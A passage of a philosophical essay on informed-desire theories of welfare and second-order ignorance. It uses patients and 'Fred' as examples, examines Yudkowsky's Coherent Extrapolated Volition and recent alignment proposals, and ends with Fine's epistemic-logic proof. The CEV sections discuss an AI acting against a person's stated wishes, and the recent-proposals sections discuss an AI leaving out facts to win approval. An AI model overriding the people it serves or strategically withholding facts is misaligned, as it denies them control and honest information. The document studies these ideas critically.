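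Lin is not a subjectivist himself. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), he argues against nearly every existing version of the view, on the grounds that a theory of welfare should give believable results for newborn infants. His claim about idealising is therefore only that cases like the river do not force a subjectivist to give up actual attitudes for informed ones.

Murphy considers two reasons for adding an information requirement and rejects both. The first is that a simple desire theory cannot deal with desires that rest on false beliefs, but Murphy thinks it can do so in a principled way. The second is that a false belief taints the desires it produces, and he sees no reason to discount a desire merely because of how it began. For example, a man might take up the cello because he mistakenly believes it cures asthma, and after a year love playing for its own sake. It would be strange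 to tell him that playing does him no good because a false belief led him to start.

Adding up desires causes a separate problem. Derek Parfit imagined that someone injects you with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose. You have a lifetime's supply. You satisfy another desire every day, yet it is hard to believe that your life is getting better. Heathwood answers by distinguishing two senses of "want". In one, a person is merely disposed to try to get a thing, and in the other the thing genuinely appeals to them. He counts only desires in the second sense. Whether or not this restriction is enough, requiring desires to be informed would not help, because the addict already knows everything about the drug.

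### Enoch's watch

Desire theorists who add an information requirement have to explain why. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that most of them cannot. Sobel reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. If you want your watch to be accurate, it makes sense to check the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong, so accuracy would give you no reason to replace the battery.

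On the evidential view, a person's wishes are evidence of what has value, much as a watch is evidence of the time, and information makes them more reliable. Desire theorists hold instead that wishes create value, as if a watch made the time what it is. If they are right, it is hard to see what error information could correct.

Enoch grants for the sake of argument that informed desires give the right answers in cases like the river, but he thinks that many different theories could fit those answers, and that a good one needs some further reason in its favour. He also doesn't think the informed-desire view is supported by the fact that people trust their desires more when they know more. He takes this to show that they already believe, rightly or wrongly, in facts about value that do not depend on desire. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea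 of value, and Sobel points out that several well-known idealisers were doing this.

Sobel also doubts that anyone idealises in order to get the answers they wanted. Critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want, so idealising would be a poor way to secure particular answers. His main reply, which he illustrates with the ice-cream test, is that information lets a desire respond to the real option instead of an imagined one. What an option would be like is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value, so a desire theorist can want people to get it right.

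That is a good answer to the charge that idealising has no motive. It does not show that actual desires are the wrong ones to count, but Sobel does not need it to. He discusses Donald Hubin's alternative, which counts only the intrinsic desires people actually have. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel concedes that this makes relying on actual desires much easier to accept.

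Even if a good wish responds to the option as it really is, the person may not have to know which parts of the option she cannot see, because knowing this does not make her wish respond to them. Suppose someone tastes pistachio ice cream while she has a cold. If she knows about the cold, she can come back next week, which is a real advantage, but she has not tasted the pistachio any better than someone who hasn't noticed their cold. Similarly, if a patient does not know what twenty years on a drug would be like, her wish cannot respond to that, whether or not she is aware that she doesn't know.

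Sobel's reply more directly supports requiring awareness of uncertainty when that uncertainty is part of what a person wants. Someone who wants a lottery ticket without realising that most tickets lose does not want the ticket as it is. This reasoning applies less well to the unstudied drug, even if taking it could also be called a gamble. Sobel is interested in facts about what it would be like to live with an option, and the lack of a trial does not make a harmless drug harmful.

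Some idealisers ask for less than full information, and their conditions do not require awareness either. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, a condition the unaware patient may well meet. Dorsey, who thinks that subjectivists must idealise but that most of them do it in the wrong way, comes closer to requiring awareness. According to Jian, he suggests that a person genuinely values something only if she would still favour it with full information and after considering the different ways it might be. The unaware patient has not considered how the drug might turn out, but she can still meet this condition because it concerns what she *would* favour if she did.

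### The wrong glass

Humeans about reasons for action face the same problem. They hold that a person's reasons come from her desires, and that no principle of rationality rules out wanting any particular thing. Yet most of them deny that misinformed desires give reasons. In an example from Williams, a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Jian argues that anyone who rejects this desire as misinformed is criticising its content, which Humeans say nobody can do.

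If the man wants the glass only as a means to a pleasant drink, Humeans have an easy explanation, because drinking petrol is a terrible means to that end. But he might instead want to get hold of the glass of gin in front of him as an end in itself. Jian thinks that Sobel's reply helps if desires matter because they show what a person will like, but much less if they matter because they show what a person is committed to bringing about. A pregnant woman may commit herself to full-time motherhood whether or not she will enjoy it, and her commitment is no less genuine if she has quite the wrong idea of what it is like.

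Jian's own explanation is that misinformed desires are often infeasible. The European explorers who searched for El Dorado, a golden kingdom in South America, had a good idea of what finding it would be like and would have been delighted to find it, but it did not exist. Jian holds that desire aims at changing the world, much as belief aims at truth, so a desire that nothing could fulfil fails by its own standard. Humeans must then accept at least one principle about the content of desires, that a desire for an end is rationally defective unless it is minimally feasible.

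This principle is more convincing for plans than for wishes. A dying woman can rationally wish to see her granddaughter grow up. Jian does say that the principle is most plausible for intentions, decisions and commitments. In any case, a theory of welfare hardly needs it. If the explorers never find El Dorado, their desire is frustrated, and the actual-desire theory can count this as bad for them whether or not they were entitled to the desire.

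Whether a wish is feasible also does not depend on whether the person knows what she does not know. The unaware patient wants a drug that exists and will bring her relief. The mistaken patient's wish would be infeasible only if she wanted, for its own sake, a drug that trials had shown to be safe.

### What the patients want the drug for

Suppose the aware patient, the mistaken patient and the unaware patient all want quick relief as an end, and the drug provides it. On the actual-desire theory, the relief is good for each of them, and equally good if they want it equally strongly. Neither error nor unawareness reduces its value. If the drug is harmless, there may be nothing else to count. If it destroys the liver, each patient faces years of wanting to work, travel and stay out of hospital, and being unable to. On the earlier figures of 10 for the relief and −40 for the harm, the total for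 each patient is −30.

Awareness can still make small differences, because knowing about a gap in one's knowledge can produce new wishes. The aware patient may want to learn the drug's long-term effects, and if nobody can tell her, she has a frustrated wish that the other two lack. She may also start wanting the drug not to harm her liver. If it doesn't, she has an extra satisfied wish, but it would be odd if she were better off than the unaware patient simply for having thought of the danger.

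Heathwood uses Lois to raise this puzzle. She overhears other visitors talking about how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and forms a wish that it not happen to her. She gets her wish and is no better off. Heathwood again answers that only wants involving genuine attraction count. Lois knows that dinosaurs are extinct, and she feels nothing at the thought. The patient may really be in danger, so her wish for a healthy liver probably matters a good deal to her, and it is less clear that getting it leaves her no better off.

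Often, a patient wants a drug only as a means to health. Under a theory that counts only ends, her wish for the drug doesn't count, whether or not it is informed. She still needs to know whether the drug will make her healthy to choose well, and her doctor needs to know this to advise her. But her wish for health counts even without that information. When the doctor warns her about her liver, he is helping her get the health she already wants.

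Heathwood now doubts that a theory should count only ends. If the patient is delighted to get her prescription, perhaps that is a small good even if the tablets don't work. The appeal of getting it would then count, along with everything that follows.

Some patients also want, for its own sake, to know what is missing from the evidence when they make a decision. If a doctor doesn't tell such a patient about the missing studies, he frustrates one of her actual wishes, even if the drug is harmless and she never finds out. The actual-desire theory can therefore treat awareness as good in itself for people who want it, but as useful at most for those who would rather not know.

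### A grudge and a grave

The actual-desire theory has worked so far because acting in ignorance usually leads to frustration later, but sometimes it never does. The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) discusses a man who wants Joe to suffer because he wrongly believes that Joe has injured him. If Joe does suffer, and the man never learns the truth or regrets his wish, the theory seems to imply that Joe's suffering has made the man's life better.

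The post argues that this case does not support an information requirement, whichever of two desires the man has. He may want Joe to suffer only if Joe is guilty. Joe is innocent, so his suffering does not give the man what he wanted, and the actual-desire theory already gives the right answer. Or the man may want Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent. Telling him the truth would then not change his desire, so an information requirement would not exclude it. The post compares this desire to wanting to count blades of grass, and concludes that a desire theorist must presumably accept it, however strange it is.

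But an in-between case may be the most common. The man might want Joe to suffer for its own sake, without any condition in mind, and still stop wanting it as soon as he learned that Joe was innocent. People seldom make their wishes conditional on things they take for granted. An information requirement would exclude this wish, but the actual-desire theory apparently has to count it.

A defender could say that the wish must always have been conditional, since it would disappear if the condition were not met. This reply is risky because it makes what the man *actually* wants depend on what he would want if he knew more, which is what his informed counterpart wants. The same reasoning would also attribute conditions to wishes that never had them. The man who stopped wanting a knee replacement after watching a hundred recordings of surgery had not wanted a new knee only on condition that the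 operation was bloodless.

Perhaps people resist counting the grudge only because it is cruel. We can test this with a kinder wish. A woman spends thirty years tending a war grave that she believes is her grandfather's. She began for his sake, but the tending has long since become something she wants for itself. The grave is actually a stranger's, because a clerk confused two names, and she dies without finding out. If anyone had told her, she would have stopped at once.

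Whether the woman got what she wanted depends on how we describe her wish. Jian notes that a wish for the gin in this glass cannot come true if the glass contains petrol, but a wish for any gin within reach can if there is some nearby. Similarly, if the woman wanted to tend her grandfather's grave, she never got what she wanted, and the actual-desire theory can explain why her life lacked something. This explanation works as long as she still had that wish. If by the end she only wanted to look after this particular grave, she got her wish every week for years, and the theory has to count every visit fully toward her well-being.

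Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to require some information, but not to require awareness of one's ignorance. Suppose she had heard that the records were unreliable and had gone on tending the grave anyway. She would have known there was a question she could not answer, but the man in the grave would still have been a stranger.

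## Extrapolated volition and wishes people cannot yet form

Suppose the woman who tended the wrong grave fell ill and asked a friend to take flowers there for her. If the friend knew about the clerk's mistake, he could leave them at the grave she described or at her grandfather's. She asked for the stranger's grave, but would have asked for her grandfather's if she had known. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should help humanity by acting on this second kind of wish, what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

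Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. He expected the people who built such an AI to be wrong about morality in ways they could not see. If they gave it a short list of moral principles and one was mistaken, the AI might enforce the mistake forever. Yudkowsky suggests that some practice we now consider normal may one day look as bad as slavery does to us. People who have never questioned the practice are in second-order ignorance about it, so asking them what they want would not reveal the problem.

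### What the definition includes

Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as our wish "if we knew more, thought faster", and adds several other conditions. Knowing more corrects factual mistakes. Thinking faster, which for him includes thinking better, gives a person the ideas they would have come up with given more time. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

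People also wish they were different. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting others. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would see that he simply hates Steve, but Fred doesn't realize he is wrong about his own motive. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

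The AI also has to estimate how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody grows up alone. It then acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. People's wishes also apply to the procedure itself. Someone's volition includes only the desires they would want it to include, and the AI can rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would want that. Yudkowsky therefore calls the procedure an "initial dynamic", a way of finding out what arrangement people want, which may be something other than the procedure itself.

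Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference website, presents the idea as a target for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals they should. The AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI would prevent the first and not interfere with the second.

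Arbital is more cautious than the original essay about when to try extrapolated volition. Even "know more" is hard to specify without value judgements, and an AI that pursues an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than one that carries out limited tasks. Arbital therefore recommends trying it with a second advanced AI at the earliest. Its proposal includes everyone's wishes, even those of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes.

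### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far to trust one.

Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and the AI has no way to find out whether you will, your volition about the banana is spread out.

Muddle is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, but would complain indignantly if you didn't.

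Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish became obvious to them. Fred, for example, might need one before he gave up killing Steve. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky's example is a far-future self who values cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could follow.

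A wish can have spread without distance. Your wish for a banana, for example, is hard to predict but easy to explain. Unawareness does not always involve much distance either. The unaware patient has never considered her drug's long-term effects, but if her doctor told her that nobody had studied them, she would understand at once why she might want to wait.

### Two questions for Fred

Fred faces two very different questions in the essay. In one, he knows that exactly one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that simply giving Fred box A would not really help him, because he wanted the diamond and chose A only on a wrong guess.

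If Fred recognises that he is guessing, he can ask to look inside the boxes before choosing. If he is wrongly certain that the diamond is in box A, he sees no need to look. Either way, learning that the diamond is in box B would be enough to make him want that box, because he already wants the diamond.

The other question is what the code of an AI that is good for humanity should look like. This time Fred is a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI. He cannot guess at an answer, because he does not know what the question means or which further questions it raises. Telling him that an AI is a thinking machine would not help him much. He would have to study many subjects, learn new skills and work through moral problems that he does not yet know how to pose. Yudkowsky estimates that even a successful crash course would take years, and that versions of Fred with slightly different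 histories would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would even recognise these later Freds, who would have rejected so many of the islanders' beliefs.

Suppose an AI traces a hundred courses that Fred's education might take. All hundred lead him to box B for the diamond, but they lead to different wishes about AI. In 40 he ends up wanting an AI that cures diseases and otherwise leaves the Islets alone, in 35 he wants one that governs the Islets, and in 25 he wants no AI at all. There is therefore no single thing Fred would want if he understood the question about AI, because his wish depends on how he came to understand it.

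| | The diamond | The code |
|---|---|---|
| What Fred does not know | Which box to choose | Which questions to ask |
| Whether he can recognise the gap | Yes, since he is guessing | Not until he learns what an AI is |
| What would fill it | One fact | Years of learning |
| Where this would lead | To box B | To several different answers |
| Distance | Short | Medium or long |

Fred's present wishes still have some bearing on the code. Yudkowsky points out that Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips, although he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is. If 98 of the hundred later Freds would also reject that AI, his answer is hardly in doubt. A person's wishes can therefore apply to a question they cannot yet ask.

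The unaware patient is more like the Fred who wants the diamond than the Fred who has never heard of AI. She has not thought of the missing studies, but she knows what a study is and already wants a healthy liver. Learning that the studies are missing would let her apply the wishes she has. The hunter-gatherer would have to form many new wishes, and it is much less clear that an AI could work these out for him.

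### How far the safeguards help

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should give more weight to a distant self's "no" than to its "yes". The AI would need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into one. It would trust a "yes" less the more the distant self differed from the present one, the less predictable its wishes were, and the more they conflicted. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

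Of all the safeguards, this one best addresses unawareness, because it can protect people from dangers they have never thought of. If the patient's distant self would refuse the drug because it harms her grandchildren, the AI could heed the refusal even though nobody today could explain the harm to her. But refusing the drug also leaves the patient in pain. The AI can partly avoid this problem by considering how many possible futures it would rule out. Forbidding one drug usually leaves a patient with plenty of other options, though not if it is the only drug that works.

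Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that these rules about agreement and influence would make it too hard for people to replace a poor procedure with a much better one. He decides that the initial version should include them only if they do not interfere. Someone who relied on the extra weight given to "no" therefore could not be sure of having it from the start.

The AI should also leave options open where people's futures depend on decisions they have not yet made. Because the later Freds are split 40, 35 and 25, it would not choose an AI for the Islets, and would keep all three possibilities available while Fred learned more. This gives Fred the time he most needs. Waiting is less useful when the delay would settle the question. If a disease will kill most of the islanders within five years, an AI that waits ten years for Fred to make up his mind has in effect decided against the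 cure.

When spread and muddle become too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down safely, rather than guess. An AI that does this treats its own ignorance much as the aware patient treats hers, which is an advantage over a confident machine. But it can only respond to uncertainty that it detects. If all hundred courses of Fred's education rest on the same false assumption, the later Freds may agree with one another, and the AI will then detect no spread.

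Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit on extrapolation by human beings. A helper should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. A helper could follow this rule and still tell the unaware patient about the missing studies, since the patient would readily see why they mattered. The rule does not allow the helper to decide for the hunter-gatherer what kind of AI he would want after ten years of study. It leaves such ignorance in place because the alternative is to trust somebody who claims to know Fred's mind better than Fred does.

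Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to the AI. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred by granting the wish and shooting him. The AI may therefore go against what Fred says, which makes it much more important that it has extrapolated his wishes correctly.

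### A parliament of possible selves

A person's extrapolated volition looks very much like the advice of their fully informed counterpart, so Rosati's and Sobel's objections to such counterparts seem to apply to it too. In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson reply that the two ideas serve different purposes. A full-information account defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a believable answer in every case. An AI would use extrapolated volition to find out what is good for people, and a reasonably accurate method may be enough for that.

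They also suggest a method based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and following different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. This lets the AI combine the views the person would hold at different times, which Sobel thought would give conflicting advice. Each member of the parliament lives only one life, so the method also avoids the worry that someone who lived many lives in turn, with amnesia in between, might go mad or be unable to compare them.

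Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament's members, who are improved versions of a person, might still judge the ordinary person to be better off dead. A reader's comment on Arbital's page suggests giving them only the knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time and resources, so that they would see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. Members may still misjudge lives they have not led, since none has experienced every life. And if most of the possible paths would drive the person mad, a parliament chosen at random could have a mad majority.

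A parliament of the hundred later Freds could reach a decision about the code, but the most popular option would start with only 40 votes. The AI's safeguards would have left that question open, and a vote would hide the reason for leaving it open. The parliament also could not discuss a danger that none of its members had ever thought of.

In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay, Yudkowsky describes the basic step as separating what a person ultimately values from what they believe. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach believing it is water, the AI replaces that belief with its own more accurate one and works out what the person would then choose. This explains why a single fact is enough in the diamond case. The step works less well for the code, because the years of study would change what Fred values as well as what he believes. Yudkowsky says that getting coherent advice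 out of a messy human mind is not trivial.

The reply that an AI needs only a useful method is also unavailable to some who believe in extrapolated volition. A LessWrong page describes a companion moral theory that defines what is right for a speaker at a given time as what extrapolating that speaker's mind at that time would yield. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because "right" would still refer to the extrapolation of your mind as it was before the pill. Since the theory offers a definition, its defenders have to answer the objections to informed counterparts directly. If Fred's extrapolation has three possible results, it is hard to see which one his "right" refers to.

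### People who would rather not know

Some people are proud of their ignorance and want to stay that way. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition*, another post from the same community, calls such a person an obscurantist. It asks how much of their identity would be left if an AI extrapolated their wishes using the knowledge they reject.

One reply is that the AI can use the knowledge without passing it on. A man who doesn't want to learn the plot of a film can still let a friend who knows it choose his seat. This answers the objection for people who only want to avoid knowing something, but not for people who also want to act as if they did not know it.

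Another reply relies on the condition that an AI should extrapolate people only as they would wish. An obscurantist who rejects every change to their desires would then have no personal extrapolated volition, so the AI would have nothing to impose on them. *Extrapolating an Obscurantist's Volition* answers that a proposal meant to satisfy people's desires would then have failed this person. The instruction to use more knowledge may contradict the instruction to respect the person's wishes about how to use it.

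A commenter on the post gives a harder example. A woman with cancer can choose conventional treatment, which has a 10 per cent chance of success, or homeopathy, which has a 0.1 per cent chance. She believes that nobody can know whether homeopathy works, and concludes that its chance must be 50 per cent. Conventional treatment better serves her wish to survive. But she may also wish always to decide as if the chance were 50 per cent. People have died for their beliefs, so that wish, if strong enough, might outweigh her wish to survive even after extrapolation.

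The woman knows that she does not know whether homeopathy works, so she appears to meet the awareness requirement. But she is wrong about the evidence, because she thinks that nobody else could know either, and this error could take away almost all of her chance of survival. If she chose homeopathy in order to live, an AI that corrected the error would be doing what she wants. If she would keep to her rule after seeing the evidence, the correction would not change her wish, and it is difficult to call that wish uninformed.

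Refusing knowledge is also different from never having thought of it. A person who says "don't tell me whether I carry the gene" already knows that they might carry it. The unaware patient has not refused to hear about the missing studies, so the obscurantist's case gives an AI no reason to ignore those studies when it works out what she would want.

### Deciding what counts as wiser

Fred needs something like wisdom as well as facts for the code, and the AI needs some way to tell wisdom from other changes in him. Yudkowsky thinks the AI must begin with Fred's own judgement. It can ask what Fred would call wise if he knew more and thought faster, then put the same question to the resulting Fred, so that each step starts from a standard the previous Fred accepts. It also keeps track of the growing distance from the original Fred. It cannot ask what Fred would call wise if he were wiser, because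 that assumes the answer.

The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the steps. LessWrong distinguishes valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. According to the page, people's own higher-order standards determine which is which. Those standards would exclude the pixels, since hardly anyone would accept such a pattern as a reason, but they help much less in choosing between two courses of education that both seem respectable. One might make Fred more loyal to his people and the other more impartial, and each later Fred might consider himself the wiser. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different results, each best by its own standard, and he does not mind as long as all of them are good places to live. But one would already need a standard for judging them to know that they are.

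The people who build the AI can also pass on their own ignorance. Suppose eighteenth-century doctors, who believed that bad air causes fevers, had simulated a world in which a surgeon could spend fifty years becoming wiser. They would have checked the simulation against what they thought they knew and adjusted it until bad air caused fevers there too. Despite his experience, the surgeon would finish with a false theory of infection, and more time in the simulation would only make him more certain of it.

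Arbital suggests that builders might first make an AI that works out what they mean by their instructions, and then tell it to extrapolate people's volition. This would help if the builders had something definite in mind but could not express it precisely. But if they have no idea what makes a process wise, the AI will find no answer in their minds, just as it would find no opinion about computer code in the mind of the hunter-gatherer.

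### What the AI does not know

In Arbital's version, a person's informed counterpart knows everything *the AI* knows. If the AI has never considered whether a drug affects patients' grandchildren, neither has the counterpart, and both may confidently recommend the drug. This could happen even if the AI knew far more than any doctor.

The most obvious precaution is to check the result before acting on it. Yudkowsky discusses appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But he expects that some features of even a very good future would horrify us, as much of life in 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build such an AI, look at the future it predicts, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. They lose the benefit of their wiser selves' judgment if they reject the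 result, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a fault in the machine that destroys them. It is hard for a judge to tell a fault from an improvement without the concepts needed to understand the future.

Trying again does not necessarily help. Arbital warns that if a project rejected a dozen versions before accepting one, the accepted version would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Repeated checking selects for hidden flaws because people reject the versions whose flaws they can see.

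One such flaw turned up in Bostrom's parliament. In his original proposal, the members negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a member picked at random becomes dictator. According to a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023, Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who really wants others to suffer. Suppose 99 members in a hundred would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, and the remaining member would create one worth −100. An ordinary member can then expect

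(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −100) = −0.01

from a random dictator. A future worth nothing at all would be slightly better, so the ordinary members would do well to give the cruel one everything in exchange for a promise to do no harm. Yudkowsky's note concludes that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, is not clever enough to build such an AI. By that standard, people who think they are ready to extrapolate humanity's volition should worry about how many similar mistakes nobody has yet noticed.

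### False beliefs and missing ones

Recent work on alignment shares the 2004 essay's distrust of people's present wishes, but much of it does not try to predict what ideal versions of people would want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats coherent extrapolated volition as a forerunner of its own aim, AI that helps people flourish. It does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it considers today's many AI systems and users instead of a single superintelligence. Fred's education in AI likewise has several possible endpoints. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that AI researchers have long relied on idealised rational agents in place of a deep understanding of human values. It also criticises current methods of training language models on people's preferences for treating those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

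Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should meet fixed standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness even when people would prefer otherwise. They discuss asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false, a method that comes close to extrapolation. They consider this better than recording what people like, but only a partial solution, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. The method is useful for the mistaken patient, who believes that trials showed her drug to be safe. It does not work in the same way for the unaware patient, because she has no belief about the trials to question.

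Kazeev and Phan's standard of honesty helps the patient more than their standard of accuracy does. They count an answer as dishonest if it is strategically incomplete in order to win approval. An AI that knew about the missing studies and left them out to keep her happy would break this rule, even if everything it told her was true. The rule does not cover an AI that left the studies out because it had not thought of them.

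The most precise of these recent proposals is a constraint called epistemic integrity, which Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose for AI systems that deal with people over a long time. They argue that such systems inevitably shape what people want, and that alignment should therefore set limits on how they do it. The constraint covers beliefs that influence a person's preferences. If *b* is such a belief before an interaction, *b′* is the same belief afterwards, and *error* measures how far a belief is from what the evidence supports, then for every such belief:

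expected error(*b′*) ≤ error(*b*)

The AI must not be expected to make any of these beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran apply this constraint only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. They add that the AI may also help reduce errors where there is reliable evidence.

This rule forbids the AI from increasing a person's error but doesn't require it to correct the error. The mistaken patient gives a probability of 0.1 to the true statement that nobody has studied the drug's long-term effects. Under the Brier score, which Kanwal and Tran recommend for forecasts, her error is the square of the gap between that probability and 1, which is 0.9², or 0.81. If the AI falsely reassures her and the probability drops to 0, her error rises to 1 and the AI has broken the rule. If the AI says nothing, her error stays at 0.81, which the rule allows.

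The unaware patient gives the statement no probability at all, so there is no error to measure. An AI that says nothing to her also keeps to the rule. If it raises the question and she gives a probability of 0.6 to there being no studies, her new belief has an error of 0.16. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the designer scores a missing belief. If it counts as an error of 0, the AI has broken the rule by telling her something true and important. If it counts as a probability of 0.5, the AI has reduced her error from 0.25 to 0.16.

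Limiting false beliefs therefore does little by itself to address unawareness. It helps if the unaware patient has silently assumed that her drug is safe and the AI treats this assumption as a belief. Otherwise, a designer would need a further rule, such as requiring the AI to mention any question it knows of whose answer could change what the person wants. This rule would be much closer to an awareness requirement, though it would still cover only questions the AI has thought of.

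Two of the other constraints in *Constructive Alignment* affect people like Fred. When an AI is unsure what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran want it to preserve or expand that person's future options, much as the 2004 essay recommends. They also want to limit how far and how fast an AI may change a person's preferences, compared with how these would have developed otherwise. This protects people from manipulation, but the education that would end Fred's unawareness would also change his preferences a great deal. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by suggesting that in education, an AI's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. An AI could then teach Fred as much as a good tutor would, and after some years he could decide for himself what he thinks of the code.

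## Whether people can detect their own second-order ignorance

A tutor can tell Fred, the islander who has never heard of AI, that there is a subject he has never thought about. It is less clear that Fred could find this out by himself, or that the unaware patient could notice that she has never considered her drug's long-term effects. If people cannot find such gaps on their own, they seem to have no way to check whether they meet an awareness requirement. In *Ignorance of ignorance*, the philosopher Kit Fine (2017) proves that, under plausible assumptions, nobody can know that they are in second-order ignorance about a particular question.

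### Fine's proof

Let p be the statement "this drug harms the liver", and let Kp mean that the patient knows that p. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Fine defines three conditions:

- The patient is *ignorant whether* p if she knows neither p nor its opposite: Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p.
- She is *Rumsfeld ignorant* of p if she is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is: Ip ∧ ¬KIp.
- She is *second-order ignorant* whether p if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p: IIp = ¬KIp ∧ ¬K¬Ip.

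Rumsfeld ignorance is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke of "unknown unknowns". This is what was called second-order ignorance in the earlier discussion of the three patients, and both the mistaken patient and the unaware patient have it. Fine uses "second-order ignorance" for IIp, which is defined slightly differently.

The proof about Rumsfeld ignorance begins with the assumption that the patient knows she is Rumsfeld ignorant of p, so that K(Ip ∧ ¬KIp).

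1. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them, so KIp.
2. Whatever a person knows is true, so ¬KIp.
3. These contradict each other, so she cannot know it.

She could not know that she was overlooking her ignorance about the liver, because she would then know about that ignorance and so would not be overlooking it.

Fine's result about IIp needs one more assumption, that whoever knows something knows that they know it. Philosophers call this positive introspection, and the logic S4 includes it. If the patient is not ignorant whether p, she knows the answer, and by positive introspection she knows that she knows it. She therefore also knows that she is not ignorant. So if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant, she must be ignorant, which means that IIp implies Ip. By definition, IIp also implies that she does not know that Ip. Together these amount to Rumsfeld ignorance,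 which she cannot know about, so she cannot know that IIp either.

In S4 this leaves only three possibilities for any question. A person may know the answer, or may be ignorant of it and know that they are, like the aware patient. Otherwise they do not know whether they are ignorant, do not know whether they are in *that* condition, and so on without end. Nobody can miss a gap in their knowledge and also know that they have missed it.

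Fine compares second-order ignorance to a black hole with "no epistemic escape". This is too bleak a description of patients, because the proof concerns what one person can know about herself at one time. The doctor can know that the patient has overlooked the missing studies, and once he has told her, she can know that she had overlooked them until then.

The proof doesn't refute the awareness requirement either. Nobody can knowingly hold a false belief, but it is still reasonable to want people's wishes to rest on true beliefs. The proof implies that a patient who has missed a gap in her knowledge cannot identify it as one she has missed. Something has to bring the question to her attention, and she is then aware of the gap.

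The requirement should be about questions because people can often know which questions they cannot answer, while a rule that told them to know which truths they were missing would be impossible to follow. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a proof that nobody can know a truth of the form "p, and I do not know that p". The patient can't know both that the drug harms the liver and that she doesn't know it does, but she can easily know that she does not know *whether* it does. *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) places Fitch's result and Fine's in a single hierarchy of kinds of ignorance.

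### How much depends on introspection

Positive introspection is controversial. A retired nurse might be asked in a quiz for the normal range of a blood test and give the right answer at once, from training she had forty years ago, while thinking she is guessing. She seems to have known the answer without knowing that she knew it. People also say "I'm not sure whether I know her number", and they seem to be reporting something they have noticed about themselves. But in S4, someone who really is ignorant of whether they know the number can never know that they are.

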